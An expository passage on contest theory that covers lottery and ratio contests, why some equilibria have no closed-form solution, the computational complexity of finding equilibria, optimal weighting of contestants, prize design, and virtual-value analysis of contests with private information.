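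For two contestants who value the prize at 1 and 1/2, the formula gives a total effort of 1/3 in the lottery, slightly less than the average of 3/8 in a rank-order contest. If the stronger contestant's value doubles to 2, total effort rises to 2/5 in the lottery but falls to 5/16 in the rank-order contest. An organiser who wants effort from a badly matched pair may therefore do better with a lottery.

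### How the formula disappears

When r = 1/2, effort is (p_i·Y)², and the condition for a best choice becomes

p_i = v_i/(v_i + T), where T = 2Y².

This chance is never zero, so everybody competes. The first bit of effort is extremely productive when r is below 1, and even a contestant with a low value finds some effort worthwhile. The chances must again add up to 1:

v₁/(v₁ + T) + v₂/(v₂ + T) + … + v_n/(v_n + T) = 1.

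With two contestants, the solution is T = √(v₁v₂). With three, clearing the fractions gives the cubic equation

T³ − (v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + v₂v₃)·T − 2v₁v₂v₃ = 0.

Each further contestant raises the degree of the equation by one. The cubic still has a formula. If a stands for (v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + v₂v₃)/3 and b for v₁v₂v₃, then

T = 2√a · cos(⅓·arccos(b/(a√a))).

For values of 1, 3/4 and 1/2, this gives T ≈ 1.46 and winning chances of about 41%, 34% and 25%. The standard version of the formula uses only square roots and cube roots, but it passes through complex numbers on the way to T unless all three values are equal. Four contestants lead to an equation of the fourth degree, whose formula is much longer. With five contestants, the equation is a quintic. If their values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it is

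T⁵ − 85T³ − 450T² − 822T − 480 = 0.

### Why roots cannot solve it

The Abel–Ruffini theorem shows that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every quintic equation. *Why There's No Quintic Formula* dates the theorem to 1824 and Galois's fuller explanation to 1832, and traces the obstacle to the symmetries of the equation's solutions.

A quintic's coefficients depend on all five of its solutions in the same way, so relabelling the solutions leaves the coefficients unchanged. A formula has to get from the coefficients to a particular solution, which relabelling does change. Arithmetic on the coefficients can't produce a value that changes under relabelling, but taking a root can, because a number has two square roots, three cube roots and so on.

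However, roots can produce only a limited kind of difference. If R is the k-th root of a quantity that no relabelling changes, then a relabelling can only multiply R by a number whose k-th power is 1. The order of these multiplications does not matter, so applying relabelling A, then relabelling B, then undoing A, then undoing B returns R to its starting value.

Now let A rotate solutions 1, 2 and 3, and let B rotate solutions 3, 4 and 5. The four steps together rotate solutions 2, 3 and 5, so they do not cancel out for the solutions. Every rotation of three solutions can be made this way from two others, so no rotation of three can change R. The next layer of roots starts from quantities that these rotations leave unchanged, so the same argument applies to it. However many layers a formula has, its result stays the same under every rotation of three solutions. Some of these rotations move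 any given solution, so the formula cannot equal that solution. With four or fewer solutions, the argument fails because the combined relabellings leave every solution in place after a few rounds.

The argument applies only to quintics whose solutions allow every relabelling, and some allow fewer. With five identical contestants, for example, the solution is T = 4v. *Galois Lite* (Stewart, 2010) uses fairly elementary tools to prove that x⁵ − 80x + 30 = 0 has no solution in radicals.

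The quintic for the values 1 to 5 has none either, which can be proved from the remainders of its coefficients on division by small primes. Division by 5 leaves T(T⁴ − 2), and T⁴ − 2 does not split further. If the original polynomial split into factors with rational coefficients, one of its solutions would have to be a whole number, but all five lie strictly between whole numbers. Division by 7 leaves (T² + T + 4)(T³ − T² + 3T + 6). By a theorem of Dedekind, some permitted relabelling then swaps two solutions and rotates the other three. Applying it three times swaps the two and leaves the rest in place. For a quintic that does not split, one such swap means that all 120 relabellings are permitted.

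### What Ewerhart's theorem covers

Ewerhart proved a general theorem about this obstacle in ratio contests with complete information (working paper 2024; published in the *Journal of Public Economic Theory*, April 2026). Bilò, Mavronicolas and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Discrete Tullock Contests* that Ewerhart's work includes a five-player contest whose only equilibrium cannot be written in terms of roots.

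The theorem covers individual efforts, winning chances and payoffs, and the example with r = 1/2 shows why a formula for any one of these would give formulas for the others. A formula for p_i would also give one for T, because T = v_i(1 − p_i)/p_i. Effort is ½·v_i·p_i(1 − p_i) and the payoff is ½·v_i·p_i(1 + p_i), so a formula for either would give p_i after solving a quadratic equation.

Total effort, which matters most to many designers, has no such formula in this example either. It equals T/2 multiplied by the sum of the squared winning chances. This expression is positive for the positive solution of the quintic and negative for the other four. A rational number would be the same for all five, so total effort is irrational. Because the degree of the equation is prime, any irrational number computed from T by arithmetic can be turned back into T by arithmetic. A formula for total effort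 would therefore give a formula for T, and T has none.

Ewerhart calls a contest tractable if its solution can be written using only arithmetic and roots, and argues that this is what economists ordinarily mean by the word. The test is precise but doesn't quite match what a designer needs. The contest with four contestants and r = 1/2 passes, but few people could learn anything from its formula. A pocket calculator can solve the contest with five contestants, even though that contest fails the test.

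The left-hand side of the equation for T falls steadily as T rises. For the values 1 to 5, it is 5 at T = 0 and below 1 at T = 15, so the solution lies between 0 and 15. Checking the midpoint shows which half of this range contains the solution, and thirty such steps locate it to within about 0.00000001. The solution is about 11.442. The table compares the resulting equilibrium with that of a lottery among the same contestants.

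| Value | Chance, r = 1 | Effort, r = 1 | Chance, r = 1/2 | Effort, r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.9% | 1.25 | 30.4% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 36.2% | 0.92 | 25.9% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 14.9% | 0.38 | 20.8% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0% | 0 | 14.9% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 8.0% | 0.04 |

The same method works for any exponents up to 1, even if they differ between contestants, because each contestant's chance falls as the trial value of Y rises. We can also use the equation to answer some general questions without a formula. For example, if one contestant's value rises, the left-hand side exceeds 1, so T must rise to restore the balance, which lowers everyone else's chance of winning.

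The missing formula is a greater problem for a designer who works backwards from equilibrium efforts. In *On the Optimal Design of Lottery Contests*, Fu and Wu (2018) note that this approach fails when contestants differ and effective effort is not proportional to effort. They use a different method to find the best weights to place on contestants' efforts.

### When returns to effort increase

With r above 1, a little effort buys almost nothing and a contestant has to make a substantial effort or none. Substituting the condition for a best choice into the payoff gives

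v_i·p_i·(1 − r(1 − p_i)).

Staying out pays zero, so a contestant competes only if their chance of winning, p_i, is at least 1 − 1/r. This minimum is 37.5% when r = 1.6 and 50% when r = 2.

As competition grows in a lottery, a contestant's effort eventually falls gradually to zero. With r above 1, it drops to zero all at once. Suppose r = 1.6 and a contestant values the prize at 1. The best reply is an effort of about 0.375 when the rivals' total effective effort is just below 0.347, and zero when it is just above.

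These jumps can create several equilibria. Suppose three identical contestants value the prize at 1, again with r = 1.6. All three cannot compete, because one chance in three of winning would not be worth the effort. One cannot compete alone, because that contestant could win with less effort. But any two can compete. Each exerts 0.4 and expects a payoff of 0.1, and their combined effective effort of about 0.46 keeps the third out. There are three such pairs, and the rules do not determine which one will compete.

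Some of these contests have no equilibrium in fixed efforts. If two identical contestants have an exponent above 2, each needs a better than even chance of winning to make competing worthwhile, which they can't both have. They therefore have to randomise their efforts, as contestants do when rank decides the prize.

### Deciding who competes

Knowing which contestants with exponents above 1 compete makes the rest easy. Their chances fall as Y rises, just as for exponents below 1, so repeated halving again finds the total. The last step is to check that everyone who competes is willing to compete and that everyone else prefers to stay out.

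These contests are hard to solve because there can be so many possible sets of competitors. Contestants with exponents of at most 1 do not add to the difficulty, because the total alone determines whether they compete. Those with exponents above 2 add little, because each competes only with a more than 50% chance of winning. At most one of them can therefore compete, and an algorithm can try them one by one. Most of the difficulty comes from contestants with exponents above 1 and up to 2, since several can compete at once and each may or may not do so. Ten of them allow 1,024 combinations, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰.

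He and colleagues show that the difficulty depends on how many contestants fall in this middle range. If that number grows no faster than the logarithm of n, the total number of contestants, finding an equilibrium takes polynomial time. Trying every combination is then feasible, because 2 raised to a multiple of log n is only a power of n. If the number grows as a power of n, deciding whether an equilibrium in fixed efforts exists is NP-complete.

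Trying every combination is slow, but that does not prove that no faster method exists. The proof of hardness has to show that a fast method for contests would also solve some problem already known to be hard. A suitable one is the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up exactly to a target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the target is 10. The following contest has an equilibrium in fixed efforts exactly when the answer is yes:

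1. Create one contestant for each number, with an exponent that makes the minimum chance 1 − 1/r equal to the number divided by the target. The exponents are 1.25, about 1.43, about 1.67 and 2, and the minimum chances are 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%.
2. Set each contestant's productivity so that they just break even when total effective effort is 1. They are then willing to compete only if the total is at most 1. At exactly 1, each competitor has exactly their minimum chance.
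3. Add one more contestant with an exponent of 10, who competes only for a chance of at least 90%. Set this contestant's productivity so that they stay out only if the others' total effective effort is at least 1.
4. If the extra contestant competes, the others have at most 10% to share, which is too little for any of them. The extra contestant would then be alone and could win with less effort, so this is not an equilibrium.
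5. The extra contestant must therefore stay out, which requires a total of at least 1. The others compete only if the total is at most 1, so it must be exactly 1. Their chances then add up to 100% only if their numbers add up to 10.

The numbers 2, 3 and 5 add up to 10, so those three contestants compete and the contestant with 4 stays out. If the numbers were 3, 4 and 5, no selection would add up to 10, and the contest would have no equilibrium in fixed efforts. A complete proof must also deal with rounding, since the productivities in steps 2 and 3 are rarely exact fractions.

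The construction depends on chances adding up exactly, and allowing small errors makes the problem much easier. He and colleagues offer a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. If an equilibrium exists, the scheme finds efforts from which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by changing their own. It runs in time polynomial in the contest's size and 1/ε. This may be enough for an organiser who wants to predict behaviour in one particular contest. But an approximate equilibrium does not prove that an exact one exists, and it may be only one of many.

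### Irrational equilibria

Bilò and colleagues study a contest in which reviewers choose from a fixed list of quality levels for their reviews. Each level requires a certain effort, and the reviewers share a payment in proportion to their efforts. The exponent is 1, so the lottery formula would apply if reviewers could choose any effort, but a reviewer's ideal effort usually falls between two levels. In equilibrium, each reviewer uses either one level or two neighbouring ones. Birmpas and colleagues had claimed that an equilibrium without randomisation always exists when there are three levels and reviewers may opt out, but Bilò and colleagues found counterexamples.

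The probabilities in a mixed equilibrium may be irrational numbers, which no fraction can express exactly. Suppose four identical contestants share a payment of 8 in proportion to their efforts, and each can exert an effort of 1 or 2. Moving from 1 to 2 costs a contestant one unit and raises their payment by 1.20 if no rival chooses 2, or by about 1.07, 0.95 or 0.86 if one, two or three rivals do. If everyone chooses 2 with the same probability q, the average increase in payment equals the cost when q² − 7q + 3.5 = 0. The solution is q = (7 − √35)/2, or about 54%.

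Computer scientists classify the difficulty of finding equilibria in many games using a class called PPAD, whose problems always have a solution that a computer can write down exactly in a reasonable number of digits. If a contest is described by fractions but its only equilibrium is irrational, finding that equilibrium exactly cannot belong to PPAD. Bilò and colleagues draw this conclusion from a theorem that when four identical contestants choose between two effort levels far apart, the only equilibrium is irrational.

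The claim that there is only one equilibrium cannot be right. With identical contestants and two effort levels, there is always an equilibrium without randomisation. If everyone starts at the lower level and contestants move up one at a time for as long as the next one gains by moving, the process ends when nobody at the lower level wants to move up. Nobody at the higher level wants to move down either, because the last contestant to move up gained by it and the others there are in the same position. In the example with a payment of 8, two contestants end up at each level.

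The reasoning about PPAD does apply to contests in which effort can take any value. If two contestants value the prize at 1 and 2 and r = 1/2, then in the only equilibrium T = √2 and the weaker contestant wins with probability √2 − 1, or about 41%. Because √2 is irrational, this equilibrium cannot be computed exactly as fractions, even though its formula is short.

For contests where effort comes in steps, Bilò and colleagues show that computing an exact equilibrium belongs to FIXP, a class that allows irrational answers. They also show that, for some fixed margin of error, finding an approximate equilibrium without randomisation belongs to PPAD. Their argument relies on the number of contestants, n. Total effort is roughly proportional to n, so one rival's change of effort alters another contestant's payment by an amount of the order of 1/n², which each contestant can almost ignore when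 n is large. Both results set upper limits on the problem's difficulty, but Bilò and colleagues leave open whether the approximate version is among the hardest problems in PPAD.

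## Choosing winning chances instead of rules when types are known

A designer who knows the contestants' values can treat contestants differently. Governments favour small firms in public procurement, for example, and some colleges give bonus points to minority applicants. In a ratio contest, the designer can multiply each contestant's effective effort by a weight. With a thousand contestants there are a thousand weights to choose, and working backwards would require a formula for the equilibrium under every possible set of them. Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, avoid this by choosing the contestants' chances of winning first and finding the weights afterwards. Their method has four steps:

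1. Show that each contestant's equilibrium effort depends only on their own value and their own chance of winning.
2. Use this to write the designer's objective in terms of the chances alone.
3. Find the chances that maximise it.
4. Find weights that produce those chances in equilibrium.

### From chances to efforts

Suppose contestant i values the prize at v_i, has weight α_i, and exerts effort x_i at a cost of c(x_i). Let h(x) be the effective effort that x produces before weighting, which is xʳ in the usual ratio contest. If S is the sum of everyone's weighted effective efforts, contestant i wins with probability p_i = α_i·h(x_i)/S.

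As in the unweighted contest, the gain from a little more effort equals its cost at the best choice:

v_i · α_i · h′(x_i) · (1 − p_i)/S = c′(x_i).

By the definition of p_i, α_i/S is the same as p_i/h(x_i). Substituting this removes both the weight and the total:

p_i(1 − p_i)v_i = c′(x_i)·h(x_i)/h′(x_i).

The right-hand side rises with effort, so p_i and v_i determine x_i. The weights and the rivals' efforts affect x_i only through p_i. In a lottery where each unit of effort costs one unit, the right-hand side is x_i, so x_i = p_i(1 − p_i)v_i.

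### Why weights can produce any chances

The designer can choose freely among chances only if some set of weights produces each of them. Take any chances that add up to 1, with at least two of them positive. The following weights work:

1. For each contestant with a positive chance, solve the equation above for x_i. It has exactly one solution, because the right-hand side rises from zero without limit.
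2. Give that contestant the weight α_i = p_i/h(x_i). Give everyone else a weight of zero.
3. If contestants exert these efforts, their weighted effective efforts are p_i, which add up to 1. Each contestant therefore wins with probability p_i.
4. Each active contestant's condition for a best choice holds by construction. If extra effort has constant or falling returns and constant or rising marginal costs, no other effort is better. A contestant with zero weight cannot win, and so exerts nothing.

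These efforts are therefore an equilibrium. Fu and Wu also prove that a contest of this kind has only one equilibrium, so the designer can expect contestants to choose these efforts. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing. To make one contestant certain to win, the designer gives everyone else a weight of zero, and Fu and Wu assume that the remaining contestant then wins without effort.

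### A lottery with three contestants

Suppose three contestants value the prize at 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the designer wants as much total effort as possible. In an unweighted lottery, total effort is 2/(1/1 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.6), or about 0.511. With weights, the problem is to

choose p₁, p₂ and p₃, adding up to 1, to maximise p₁(1 − p₁) + 0.8·p₂(1 − p₂) + 0.6·p₃(1 − p₃).

Contestant i's effort rises with p_i at the rate (1 − 2p_i)v_i. At the best chances this rate must be the same for all three contestants, because otherwise the designer could raise total effort by moving some chance from one to another. If λ is the common rate, then p_i = ½(1 − λ/v_i). The chances add up to 1 when λ = 1/(1/1 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.6), which is about 0.255. The best chances are then about 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29, and total effort is about 0.536.

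In the lottery the weight p_i/x_i is 1/((1 − p_i)v_i). The table gives the weights relative to that of the strongest contestant.

| Value | Chance, unweighted | Effort, unweighted | Best chance | Effort | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 0.250 | 37.2% | 0.234 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 36.2% | 0.185 | 34.0% | 0.180 | 1.19 |
| 0.6 | 14.9% | 0.076 | 28.7% | 0.123 | 1.47 |

The weakest contestant's effort rises by more than the other two contestants' efforts fall, and the total goes up by 5%.

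With n active contestants, λ is n − 2 divided by the sum of 1/v_i. The designer adds contestants in order of value, highest first, as long as the newcomer's value is above the new λ. This takes only simple arithmetic, even for thousands of contestants. For other functions h, the designer may have to find the best chances numerically, but never has to solve for an equilibrium.

### Who should compete

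The method also gives results that hold for a wide range of functions h and c. One concerns head starts, which add a fixed amount to a contestant's effective effort. In the lottery with a weight of 1, a head start of b changes the condition for a best choice to x_i + b = p_i(1 − p_i)v_i, so the contestant exerts b less effort for any given chance of winning. The designer can get more effort by removing the head start and raising the contestant's weight until the chance of winning is the same as before. Fu and Wu prove this result whenever more effort, with chances held fixed, never makes the designer worse off. The proof does not cover a designer who cares more about the contestants' welfare than about their effort, or one who can use negative head starts. In rank-order contests, head starts can be better than weights.

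A designer who excludes anyone should exclude the weakest contestants. If a weaker contestant had some chance of winning and a stronger one had none, giving that chance to the stronger one would produce more effort, because effort rises with value when the chance stays the same. Fu and Wu contrast this with a 1993 result by Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, who showed that the organiser of a rank-order contest without weights may gain by excluding the strongest contestant.

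Weights can also bring in contestants who would otherwise stay out. If four contestants value the prize at 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the fourth stays out of an unweighted lottery. With the best weights, λ is 0.24, so the fourth competes and wins 2% of the time, and total effort rises from about 0.46 to 0.505. If the fourth contestant's value were 0.2, the designer would leave that contestant out.

A designer who wants to maximize total effort should keep at least three contestants active if there are that many. With only two active, the best winning chances are 1/2 each, and near 1/2 a small change in a contestant's chance hardly affects that contestant's effort. In the example with values 1, 0.8 and 0.6, suppose the top two contestants each start with a 1/2 chance. Moving one percentage point of chance from the second contestant to the third lowers the second's effort by 0.00008 and raises the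 third's from zero to about 0.006.

With three or more contestants, nobody should have a chance of winning of 1/2 or more. A contestant exerts the same effort with a 60% chance as with a 40% chance, so the designer could use the other 20 percentage points to motivate someone else.

The answer changes if the designer cares only about the winner's effort, as a firm might when choosing a chief executive from candidates who build skills during the competition. Only the two strongest contestants should then compete, and the stronger should win more often. In the three-person example, the best winning chances are about 53% and 47%, and the winner's effort averages 0.226, compared with 0.200 in the unweighted lottery and 0.183 under the weights that maximise total effort.

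### Levelling the field

With two contestants, equal winning chances always maximise total effort. This fits what economists have often argued, that a designer should level the playing field because a close contest makes the weak try harder and keeps the strong from slacking. In the three-person lottery, the best weights favour the weaker contestants but leave the strongest most likely to win. Equal chances would give a total effort of 0.533, slightly below the maximum.

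When r is below 1, the weights themselves may favour the strong. Effort is then r·p_i(1 − p_i)v_i, so the best chances are the same for every r, but the weights that produce them are not. For the three-person example they are:

| r | Weight, value 1 | Weight, value 0.8 | Weight, value 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.190 | 1.468 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.016 | 0.998 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.976 | 0.906 |

When r is 0.25, differences in effort have little effect on who wins. Without weights, the chances would be about 36%, 33% and 31%. These are closer together than the designer wants, so the designer has to help the strongest contestant. When r is 0.4, the middle contestant gets the largest weight. Fu and Wu find the same three patterns with ten contestants whose values range from 2.9 to 2.0. The weights favour the weakest when r = 1, the seventh-strongest when r = 0.9 and the strongest when r = 0.4.

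The best set of winning chances can favour weaker contestants. Fu and Wu construct an example in which effort at first rises in proportion to p_i(1 − p_i)v_i but then levels off. A strong contestant's effort has already levelled off, so the designer gains more by raising a weaker contestant's chance. In one version, again with ten contestants, the strongest wins 9.2% of the time and the weakest 11.0%. In another, the fourth-strongest is the most likely winner. These examples depend on an unusual function h, chosen to produce this result. With the standard h(x) = xʳ and a constant cost per unit of effort, a stronger active contestant always has the higher chance.

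Fu and Wu (2020) let each contestant have their own functions h and c in the *Supplement to “On the optimal design of biased contests”*. The method still works, and the results on head starts and on keeping at least three contestants active still hold. The results that rank contestants from weak to strong do not, because a single number no longer measures strength.

### When returns to effort increase

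Fu and Wu assume that returns to effort are constant or falling (h is concave) and that marginal costs are constant or rising (c is convex). Without these assumptions, a contestant who cannot gain from a small change in effort might still gain from a large one.

With r above 1, the first condition fails. When r = 1.6, for example, a contestant competes only if their chance of winning is at least 37.5%. In the three-person example, the formula still gives best chances of 37.2%, 34.0% and 28.7%, and matching weights. But these chances are all below 37.5%, so each contestant would do better by exerting no effort than by exerting the required effort, and no weights can produce these chances. The advice to keep three contestants active also fails, because three chances of at least 37.5% add up to more than 100%.

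An exponent slightly above 1 is less of a problem. When r = 1.2, the minimum chance is about 17%, and weights can produce the chances in the example. However, Fu and Wu's proof no longer guarantees that the contest has only one equilibrium. For larger exponents, there may be no equilibrium in fixed efforts, and economists know little about the mixed equilibria.

### Choosing the prizes as well

Fu and Wu take the single prize and the function h as given. Letina, Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Optimal contest design*, let the designer choose both the prizes and the rule that awards them. In their main model, the contestants are identical, are risk-averse or risk-neutral, and find each extra unit of effort more burdensome than the last. The designer maximizes total effort minus the cost of the prizes. With n contestants, the best design gives equal prizes to n − 1 of them and nothing to the other.

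To derive this, let y₁ to y_n be the prizes from largest to smallest, some possibly zero, and let u(y) be what a prize of y is worth to a contestant.

1. Somebody who exerts no effort still gets at least the smallest prize. In equilibrium, each contestant must therefore have a payoff of at least u(y_n).
2. Adding up these payoffs shows that the total cost of effort is at most u(y₁) + … + u(y_n) − n·u(y_n).
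3. The smallest prize appears once in the sum and is then subtracted n times, so it should be zero. It rewards people who do nothing more than it rewards effort.
4. The other n − 1 prizes should be equal, because contestants who dislike risk value a given budget most when it is evenly divided.
5. The contestants should all exert the same effort, because uneven or random efforts cost more for the same total.

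If B is the prize budget, effort x* therefore satisfies n·c(x*) = (n − 1)·u(B/(n − 1)). Suppose three contestants share a budget of 1, with u(y) = √y and c(x) = x². Two prizes of 1/2 can produce an effort of 0.687 each, or 2.06 in total. A single prize of 1 can produce a total of at most 1.73, and three equal prizes produce no effort.

These figures are upper limits, and the designer still needs a rule that reaches them. One such rule is a rank-order contest with a cap at x*, in which effort above x* counts only as x*. In the example, everyone exerts 0.687 and a lottery decides which of the three gets nothing. No one has a reason to deviate, because a contestant who exerts less is certain to lose and exerting more doesn't improve the chance of a prize. Without the cap, a contestant could secure a prize with slightly more effort, so this would no longer be an equilibrium.

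A ratio contest can also reach the limit if it awards the prizes one at a time among the contestants who have not yet won. Effective effort is then c(x) raised to a power, which is 2 for two contestants, 2.4 for three and about 24 for a hundred. Each is the highest power at which an equilibrium in fixed efforts exists for that number of contestants. The rule approaches a rank-order contest as the number of contestants grows.

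The best prize structure depends on contestants' attitudes to risk. If they are risk-neutral, other divisions of the budget can do equally well, and if they like risk, a single prize is best. Letina and colleagues also show that equal prizes remain best when contestants differ slightly. When contestants differ a lot, some may have such high costs that even a guaranteed prize would not compensate them. The best design for three or more contestants is then unknown.

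For any two contestants, however, Letina and colleagues find a solution by choosing the efforts first and the rules afterwards. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to both, and effort costs the stronger contestant x₁² and the weaker one 2x₂². The designer maximises total effort, x₁ + x₂, subject to x₁² + 2x₂² = 1, which gives efforts of 0.816 and 0.408, or 1.22 in total. In a suitable ratio contest, the stronger contestant then wins two times in three, just often enough to cover their costs. The best weighted lottery for the same pair gives each an equal chance and produces a total effort of 0.60, so choosing the function h freely about doubles total effort in this case.

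A contest may not be the best way to motivate people. If the designer can observe effort perfectly, it is cheaper to pay each person a fixed sum for reaching a target, since nobody bears any risk. *Delegating performance evaluation* (Letina, Liu and Netzer, 2020) gives a reason to use a contest when an employer relies on a supervisor's reports and does not know how lenient the supervisor is. A lenient supervisor might declare that everyone had reached the target. If the set of prizes is fixed, the supervisor has to give somebody the zero prize and has no reason to misreport who deserves it.

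### How this differs from a direct mechanism

Choosing winning chances first is like using a direct mechanism, because the designer picks each contestant's outcome before looking for rules that produce it. Both approaches impose a condition that rules out outcomes contestants would upset by acting in their own interest. Fu and Wu also prove that every outcome they consider corresponds to a weighted contest. The revelation principle does not guarantee this, because it converts contests into direct mechanisms, not direct mechanisms into contests.

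The main difference is that Fu and Wu's designer already knows the contestants' values, so contestants make no reports and the only condition concerns their choice of effort. They may still earn a positive payoff, which in the weighted lottery is v_i·p_i². For example, when three contestants have values 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the strongest expects about 0.139. This payoff arises because the lottery rule gives even small efforts some chance of winning, not because contestants are rewarded for revealing their types.

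If values were private, the designer would not know who should get the weight of 1.47. Every contestant would want it, and asking them for their values would not help, because a strong contestant would gain by claiming to be weak. If the strongest contestant got that weight and the rivals' weights and efforts stayed the same, its expected payoff would rise from 0.139 to about 0.232.

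## Rewriting a contest as a direct mechanism

When types are private, strong contestants will reveal that they are strong only if their payoff from doing so is at least as high as from claiming to be weak. A formula gives the payoff each type must receive, and the designer can use it to find the best contest.

### The payoff formula

As before, let Q(z) be the chance of winning for a contestant who reports type z, and let C(z) be the average cost of the effort required. The payoff of a type v who reports truthfully is V(v) = v·Q(v) − C(v). The formula for V follows from incentive compatibility alone:

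1. Suppose type v reports a lower type z. This contestant gets the same chance of winning and the same cost as type z but values the prize by v − z more. The payoff is therefore V(z) + (v − z)·Q(z).
2. Truthful reporting must do at least as well, so V(v) − V(z) ≥ (v − z)·Q(z).
3. Type z must not gain by reporting v either, so V(v) − V(z) ≤ (v − z)·Q(v).
4. These two conditions can both hold only if Q(z) ≤ Q(v). A higher type must have at least as good a chance of winning as a lower one.
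5. As z approaches v, the conditions leave only one possible growth rate for the payoff, which is Q(v). Adding up this growth from the lowest type, here 0, gives

V(v) = V(0) + ∫₀ᵛ Q(t) dt.

Conversely, if Q never falls as the type rises and payoffs follow the formula, no type gains by lying. Q may jump, as it does when types below some level have no chance of winning. *Preliminary notes on auction design* covers this case by showing that a line with slope Q(z) touches the graph of V at z and never rises above it.

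In the earlier example of two contestants with types spread evenly between 0 and 1, a type of 0.6 wins with probability 0.6 and has a payoff of 0.18. A type of 0.8 that claimed to be 0.6 would get 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.30. The designer must therefore leave type 0.8 a payoff of at least 0.30, and the formula gives 0.32.

A designer who wants effort leaves the lowest type nothing, so V(0) = 0. The average cost of effort for type v is then

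C(v) = v·Q(v) − ∫₀ᵛ Q(t) dt.

Therefore, if two contests give each type the same chance of winning and the lowest type a payoff of zero, each type bears the same average cost in both. If n contestants have types spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the highest type always wins, a contestant of type v wins with probability Q(v) = vⁿ⁻¹ and bears an average cost of C(v) = (n − 1)vⁿ/n. With two contestants, C(v) is v²/2, the equilibrium effort found earlier.

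### From effort to virtual value

Suppose each unit of effort costs one unit, so that C(v) is also the average effort of type v. Let F(v) be the probability that a contestant's type is at most v, and let f(v) be its density. The contestant's expected effort is the average of C(v) over all types:

∫ v·Q(v)·f(v) dv − ∫ [∫₀ᵛ Q(t) dt]·f(v) dv.

In the second term, Q(t) counts once for every type above t, and the probability of such a type is 1 − F(t). The term therefore equals ∫ Q(t)·(1 − F(t)) dt, and expected effort becomes

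∫ w(v)·Q(v)·f(v) dv, where w(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The function w is the virtual value, which Myerson introduced for auctions. For types spread evenly between 0 and 1, w(v) = 2v − 1. For example, giving type 0.6 a slightly better chance of winning raises that type's effort at a rate of 0.6. But it also makes claiming to be 0.6 more attractive to higher types, who make up 40% of all types. The designer has to leave them a larger payoff, which reduces effort at a rate of 0.4, so the net gain is 0.2.

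Total expected effort across all contestants equals the expected virtual value of the winner. The designer can therefore consider each combination of types separately and give the prize to the contestant with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if all virtual values are negative. If the virtual value w rises with type, this rule gives higher types a better chance of winning, so it is incentive compatible and no other mechanism can produce more expected effort.

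### Two contestants with the same distribution of types

Suppose both types are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the higher type always wins, the winner's type averages 2/3. The winner's virtual value then averages 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, which is the average total effort in an ordinary rank-order contest.

Virtual values are negative below a type of 1/2, so the designer does better by giving such types no prize. From 1/2 upwards, Q(v) is still v, and the payoff formula gives an effort of

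v² − ∫ t dt (from 1/2 to v) = v²/2 + 1/8.

The lowest type that competes exerts 1/4. The designer can therefore run a rank-order contest with a minimum effort of 1/4 and keep the prize if nobody meets the minimum. Expected total effort rises from 1/3 to 5/12. Types below 1/2 now exert nothing, which lowers the expected total by 1/24, but all higher types exert 1/8 more, which raises it by 1/8.

If the designer knew the types, it could offer the prize to the stronger contestant in return for effort worth the whole prize, and total effort would average 2/3. *Endogenous contest success functions* (Polishchuk and Tonis, 2011) points out that such take-it-or-leave-it offers make a contest unnecessary. Private information lowers average total effort by 1/4 of a unit. Of this, 1/6 of a unit goes to the contestants as payoffs, and 1/12 is the value lost when the designer keeps the prize.

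*Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* (Chawla, Hartline and Sivan, 2011) gives the general formula for the minimum effort. For n contestants with the same type distribution F, the minimum is r·F(r)ⁿ⁻¹, where r is the type at which the virtual value is zero. This is the prize's value to type r multiplied by the chance that all the rivals have lower types.

The designer has to know the distribution to set this minimum, and must withhold the prize when nobody reaches it. A designer who cannot do both may prefer to recruit another contestant. Three contestants with no minimum produce a total effort of 1/2, more than the 5/12 from two contestants with the best minimum. Chawla and colleagues use a theorem of Bulow and Klemperer that extends this comparison to any number of contestants, provided virtual values rise with type.

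### Two unlike contestants

Now suppose that contestant 1's type is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and contestant 2's between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are 2v₁ − 1 and 2v₂ − 2. When their types are equal, contestant 2 has the lower virtual value, because contestant 2 has a wider range of possible higher types, and a prize for the lower type gives those higher types a reason to understate their value.

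Contestant 1 wins if v₁ is above 1/2 and v₂ is below v₁ + 1/2. Contestant 2 wins if v₂ is above both 1 and v₁ + 1/2. So contestant 2 can win only if they value the prize at least 1/2 more than contestant 1 does. If v₁ is below 1/2 and v₂ is below 1, nobody wins.

The efforts follow from the payoff formula:

- A contestant 1 with type v of at least 1/2 wins with probability (v + 1/2)/2. The effort is v(v + 1/2)/2 minus the integral of (t + 1/2)/2 from 1/2 to v, which comes to v²/4 + 3/16.
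- A contestant 2 with type v between 1 and 3/2 wins with probability v − 1/2. The effort is v(v − 1/2) minus the integral of t − 1/2 from 1 to v, which comes to v²/2.
- A contestant 2 with a type above 3/2 always wins. Since a higher type cannot improve a chance of 100%, effort stays at 9/8.

On average, contestant 1 exerts 1/6 and contestant 2 exerts 23/48, for a total of 31/48, or about 0.646.

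In an ordinary rank-order contest between these two, type v of contestant 1 and type 2v² of contestant 2 both exert effort 2v³/3, by the shortcut for two contestants with private types. Total effort is only 13/30 (about 0.433). The table also gives the best result for a designer who must always award the prize, and who therefore gives it to the contestant with the higher virtual value even when both values are negative.

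| Rule | Contestant 1's average effort | Contestant 2's average effort | Total | Contestant 1 wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effort wins | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.433 | 33% | 0% |
| Higher virtual value wins | 0.083 | 0.458 | 0.542 | 50% | 0% |
| Higher virtual value wins, if positive | 0.167 | 0.479 | 0.646 | 31% | 25% |

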